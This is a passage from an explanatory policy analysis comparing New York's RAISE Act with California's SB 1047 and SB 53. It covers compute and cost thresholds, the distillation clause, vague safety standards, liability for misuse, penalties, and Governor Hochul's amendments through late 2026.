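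This is close to Newsom's first objection to SB 1047, and it applies about equally to both bills because they share the same thresholds. Anyone who agreed with Newsom on this point in 2024 had good reason to say that New York repeated the mistake.

There is still a case for using compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) calls it a useful proxy for a model's capabilities, since models trained with more compute tend to do better on benchmarks. A company also knows roughly how much compute it will use, so it can work out whether the law applies before it has a model to test.

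But training compute was becoming a worse proxy. Epoch couldn't estimate the training compute of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 from their test scores, because these models also use a lot of compute when they answer questions, which neither bill's threshold counts.

In mid-2025, very few models were above the bill's compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch's list had 33 models at or above 10^25 operations but only two with estimates above 10^26. These were xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, a figure Epoch labeled speculative. Epoch's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was below the threshold, and it had no figures for o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it isn't certain that the bill would have covered OpenAI on the day it passed. During the debate over the March draft, Bores guessed that the bill would cover a single-digit number of companies,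 or perhaps slightly more.

In May 2025 Epoch projected that the number of notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would grow to about 10 by 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These estimates were very uncertain, and the range for 2027 was roughly 10 to 80, depending on investment and other trends. Epoch warned that regulators would have to cope with many more models or raise their thresholds.

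The cost line does some of this automatically. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million and the price of computing then halves, a developer has to use more than 2 × 10^26 before the law applies. This keeps the law from reaching small firms as the technology spreads, as the sponsors wanted. It also means that a model as capable as the best of 2025 will eventually cost too little to be covered, even if it is no less dangerous. The efficiency problem the Alliance raised grows over time, and the cost line adds to it.

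New York's answer was the distillation clause. *NY State has a new frontier model bill*, written in support of the act when Bores introduced it, describes the clause as the biggest difference from earlier bills in the style of SB 1047. Bores said the clause was "largely in response to DeepSeek", whose cheap models had startled the industry. The clause makes sense because distillation breaks the link between cost and ability that the main threshold depends on. Distillation is also common. Toner (2026), in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, gave Google's Gemini Flash series as an example.

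The clause would miss some models from companies like DeepSeek. Bores acknowledged that it wouldn't have covered the DeepSeek model that drew so much attention, because the OpenAI model he believed it had learned from was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. He said a future version would be covered, but that would be true only if DeepSeek had also spent more than $100 million in total on frontier models. A newcomer that made one excellent copy of a frontier model for $6 million, about what DeepSeek reported spending on its V3 model, would have no duties under the bill.

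A company that distills a competitor's model also has to know whether the original is above the thresholds, and developers often don't publish that information. When Epoch tested its method of estimating compute from benchmark scores, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

In practice, the clause would mostly have applied to the big labs' own smaller models. A lab that had trained a $120 million flagship model would also have needed a safety plan for a $6 million distillation of it. Without the $5 million minimum that lawmakers added in June, it would have needed one for even the cheapest distillation.

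In California, Newsom had complained that SB 1047 was too narrow, while startups had complained that it was too broad. The Alliance made both complaints in one letter. Both could be true, since a bad threshold can cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones. But if New York had regulated capable models regardless of cost, some of the startups that the Chamber of Progress was worried about would have had to comply.

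## Were the bill's duties too vague and its penalties too heavy?

The June text required a company above the thresholds to write and publish a safety plan and to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" before deploying a frontier model. It also barred the company from deploying a frontier model that would create such a risk. The two bills were most alike in the safeguard requirement and the deployment ban, which SB 1047 had in similar words.

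### What counts as an unreasonable risk

In his veto request for NetChoice, Hedger argued that no company could confidently follow phrases such as "unreasonable risk", "reasonable protections" and "appropriately reduce". He said a general-purpose model has almost unlimited uses, so its developer can't foresee every misuse and therefore can't know whether a court will later decide that it should have done more. He expected companies to divert money from research to compliance, which would delay AI for medicine and climate science.

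The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" doesn't belong on his list, because the June text uses it only in a rule that protects developers from blame for misuse they couldn't have expected.

The rest of the argument is harder to dismiss. Suppose a lab's tests suggest that its new model would slightly help someone make a biological weapon, and its staff put the chance that release leads to 100 deaths at 1 in 10,000. The June text sets no probability at which such a risk becomes unreasonable. It also leaves open whether the model's benefits count, and whether it matters if a rival has already released a model that would help a terrorist just as much. A good lawyer would have an opinion on each point, but the lab couldn't be sure a judge would agree.

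SB 1047 gave courts more to work with. In AGORA's copy, the bill lists four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

1. the quality of its safety plan;
2. how faithfully it followed the plan;
3. how the plan and its implementation compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models;
4. how rigorously it investigated, documented and managed the risks.

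None of these was conclusive, and strictly they applied to the safeguards duty, which mentioned reasonable care, but not to the deployment ban, which didn't. A court would probably have looked at the same evidence for both. SB 1047 also told developers to consider guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

The RAISE Act was somewhat vaguer than SB 1047. The June text has no list of factors, names no standards body, and mentions industry best practices only in the rule on annual reviews. SB 1047 would have required developers to "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards", but the RAISE Act dropped "reasonable care" and required the safeguards themselves. New York's lawmakers kept the words "unreasonable risk" but left out most of the text that had helped to explain them.

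Developers still had a limited amount of guessing to do, because both duties concerned only critical harm. Most of the endless applications that worried Hedger can't plausibly lead to a catastrophe on that scale. A company would have had no reason to wonder, for example, whether a chatbot's bad tax advice was an unreasonable risk under the act.

### The case for flexible standards

Bores defended the approach in his opinion article for Transformer, writing that AI companies "know their own best practices better than regulators do", so they should choose the measures and the state should enforce a minimum. He wanted enforcement because competition pushes companies to cut safety testing. If one company spends six months on testing and its rival spends three, the rival launches first and takes some of the careful company's customers. The careful company then cuts its testing to three months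 for the next model, and later to two. A voluntary promise won't stop this, because the company that keeps it loses business.

One of the New York cybersecurity laws he cited as a model requires businesses that hold consumers' data to take "reasonable" security measures. The attorney general can sue those that don't, and has won lawsuits and settlements.

Businesses comply with reasonableness standards all the time, which is a good answer to the claim that nobody can. The alternative, writing particular tests into the statute, also has drawbacks. Some tests chosen in 2025 would have been out of date within a year or so, and developers would still have had to run them.

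But data security differs in one important way. Companies can learn what reasonable security means from decades of breaches, lawsuits and published standards, while in 2025 there was no similar history for catastrophes caused by frontier models. The first developer that the attorney general sued would have had to find out in court what the words meant. The sponsors would have given up little by including a list of factors like SB 1047's. It wouldn't have removed that problem, but it would have given developers some idea of what evidence to keep.

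### Was it a transparency bill?

The June text puts the safeguards duty and the deployment ban in a section headed "Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use." In the same article, Bores wrote that SB 53 had "similar transparency requirements". That comparison is fair for the plans and incident reports. But the RAISE Act would also stop a company from releasing a model after an alarming test result, which a pure transparency law would allow if the company published the result.

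Bores openly told readers about the ban, writing that companies must "not release models their own tests find would unreasonably risk catastrophic harms." But this is narrower than the bill's text, which doesn't mention the company's own tests. Under the bill, if a lab's tests found nothing because they were poor, a court could still decide that the risk had been unreasonable. Bores's version would have been easier to comply with, but it would also have rewarded labs for weak testing.

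Hedger also objected to the transparency requirements. He argued that making companies describe how they would reduce the risk of critical harm compels speech and so raises First Amendment concerns, citing *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a 2024 decision by the federal appeals court that covers California. That court's rulings don't bind courts in New York, and the objection applies to almost any law that requires published safety plans, including SB 53. His objection therefore isn't a reason to think the RAISE Act in particular repeated SB 1047's mistakes.

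### Harm done by other people

Critics said both bills punished developers for what other people did with their models. Hedger pointed out that nobody holds a car manufacturer liable when a driver speeds. Alliance for the Future's *The Wrong Fix* gives a similar example, in which Ford is held responsible because a criminal drove one of its trucks to a crime scene. The article claims that this "is what the RAISE act proposes to do" to AI developers.

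The definition of critical harm in the New York State Senate's print of the June text rules this out. When another person inflicts the harm, it counts as the result of the developer's activities only if all of these are true:

- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm;
- the other person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities;
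- a different design, better security or better safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced it.

The March draft had a looser test, which required only that the developer's activities had made the harm substantially easier or more likely. Under SB 1047, the test was whether the model, and the developer's handling of it, had "caused or materially enabled" the harm, with no separate requirement that the misuse be foreseeable.

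Ford would easily pass New York's test, because a truck is rarely a substantial factor in a robbery and no reasonable change to its design would stop robbers from using it. The speeding driver is a slightly better example, but car makers face lawsuits over defects that make foreseeable crashes worse, even when the driver caused the crash.

The test might catch a different kind of case. Suppose a lab knows that a popular trick gets its model to give step-by-step instructions for making a nerve agent, and it releases the model without a filter that would have blocked them. Someone follows the instructions and kills 100 people. The lab would still have a defense, because the attack has to have been a *probable* consequence of its activities. If one user in a hundred million would try such a thing, whether an attack was probable may depend on whether the court considers a single user or all of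 them together.

Read strictly, the word "probable" could also have weakened the deployment ban, which covered only risks of harm that met the definition. A 2% chance of a catastrophic attack is frightening, but it is hard to call such an attack probable. On this reading, critics who thought the bill made developers answerable for any misuse were wrong, because the ban might not have covered even a risk that serious.

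Alliance for the Future also claimed that a developer would "have to prove they were not responsible" for misuse. The June text does not shift the burden of proof to developers. The attorney general would have had to show that the developer had broken one of its duties, and the text expressly lets developers argue that someone else was to blame. A catastrophe was not in itself a violation, so a developer that had put appropriate safeguards in place and met its other duties would have owed nothing under the act if a terrorist had misused its model anyway.

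### What the attorney general could ask for

Only the attorney general could sue under the RAISE Act, and only for fines and court orders. SB 1047 also relied on the attorney general, but let that office seek damages, punitive damages and legal fees on top of fines.

In a real disaster, this difference would matter more than anything else in the penalty sections. If a violation led to $1 billion in damage, California's attorney general could have sought the full amount, while New York's could have sought $10 million, or 1% of the damage, for a first violation. Hedger's warning of "massive liability" under the RAISE Act fairly describes what a developer might have faced under SB 1047, but not the RAISE Act's fines.

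The June text did not change other laws, so victims could still have sued developers for ordinary negligence. The act would have exposed developers to a real but indirect legal risk, because victims might have used a breach of it, or of a developer's published plan, as evidence of carelessness.

### How large the fines were

SB 1047's maximum fines were 10% and then 30% of a model's compute cost, while the June text's were fixed.

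| Compute cost of the model | SB 1047, first / later violation | June text, first / later violation |
|---|---|---|
| Just over $100 million | $10 million / $30 million | $10 million / $30 million |
| $200 million | $20 million / $60 million | $10 million / $30 million |
| $1 billion | $100 million / $300 million | $10 million / $30 million |

The two bills' maximum penalties are the same for a model that just exceeds their main cost threshold, and SB 1047's are higher for any model that cost more. New York's fixed maximums are relatively heavy only for distilled models. For example, a large developer could be fined $10 million over a distilled model that cost $6 million to train.

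The two bills also differed on when a fine was possible. SB 1047 allowed fines based on compute cost only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that published its plan a week late and hurt nobody might have faced a court order and legal fees, but not one of these fines. Under the June text, any breach of the main duties could lead to a fine, including poor record-keeping or a late incident report. The amount depended on the violation's severity. There was no overall limit, so if a court counted four breaches separately, the maximum would have been $100 million.

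Jack Clark's complaint about multimillion-dollar fines for technical violations therefore fits the RAISE Act better than SB 1047. The RAISE Act's penalties were tougher than SB 1047's for small breaches but much lighter for disasters. It's hard to call the maximum penalties too heavy for companies that had each spent over $100 million on computing. For the biggest labs, they may have been too light to do what Bores wanted. A company racing to launch a billion-dollar model before a rival might accept a $10 million fine, and would worry more about an injunction against the launch.

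### What the governor removed

The legislature passed the bill in June but did not send it to Hochul until December. Hochul first proposed replacing the entire text with SB 53's, Lapowsky (2025) reported in Transformer. She treated this as her best offer, City & State (2025) reported, and the talks seemed to reach a stalemate before legislative leaders won some changes. She signed the June text on 19 December on the understanding that lawmakers would pass a chapter amendment, a separate bill making the agreed changes.

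The New York State Senate's text of the amendment repeals the June text and replaces it. Four of the provisions that had set the RAISE Act apart from SB 53 disappeared:

- **The deployment ban.** The separate safeguards duty went with it. A large developer must instead publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it, so it can break the law by releasing a dangerous model only if its own framework rules that out.
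- **The spending threshold.** The main duties now apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates. A lab with a very powerful model and no customers has much lighter duties.
- **The distillation clause.** "They just let China off the hook," one of Lapowsky's sources said, though the clause would have missed some of the Chinese models that prompted it.
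- **The higher fines.** The maximums fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

In her approval message, Hochul complained that the bill lacked "adequate specificity", which is the best evidence that someone other than a lobbyist took the vagueness charge seriously. Her complaint explains the first of these changes well enough. It doesn't explain the other three, including the cut in a fine from $10 million to $1 million, because the spending threshold, the distillation clause and the fines were already among the most specific parts of the bill.

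Analysts and people close to the talks had other explanations. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) says that SB 53's approach probably seemed less likely to provoke the industry. It also says that Hochul gave no public explanation, which overlooks the approval message. One of Lapowsky's sources guessed that Hochul feared Leading the Future, a political group funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, which had just released an ad attacking Bores over the bill. Hochul's spokesperson said donations had no effect on her decisions. Lapowsky's sources also said that the governor's proposal went further than Tech:NYC had asked, and that Tech:NYC preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's.

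A more respectable reason to copy California was that companies would not have to follow two different sets of rules. Hedger's first objection was that the bill added to a "harmful patchwork" of state laws, and Tech:NYC's *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) welcomed the alignment for that reason. So the agreement shows that the critics had influence and that the governor shared at least one of their complaints. It is weak evidence that the deployment ban was unworkable, since no developer had yet tried to comply with it.

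The industry didn't get everything it wanted. An attempt to extend the deadline for incident reports from 72 hours to as much as California's 15 days failed, according to Berman and Oberfield (2025), *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*. The amendment also created an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules, so the sponsors could no longer say that the act set up no new regulator. Hochul gave developers some reassurance about misuse by others. According to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, she said in her message that a company reporting an incident with a model that an outsider had modified could describe the limits of what it knew.

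### Was the June text ever in force?

The June text, including its deployment ban and $10 million fines, was apparently law in New York for about eight days. It was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, and Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act enters into force* gives that date as 19 March 2026. Lawmakers introduced the amendment on 6 January and finished passing it on 11 March, but Hochul did not sign it until 27 March, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Her signature moved the starting date to 1 January 2027. There is no sign that anyone enforced the ban or the fines before then.

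As of early December 2026, the amended act has not yet taken effect. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported that the new office opened registration for large frontier developers on 10 November. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

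The amendment did not restore the outside audits that lawmakers had dropped in June 2025. But Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).
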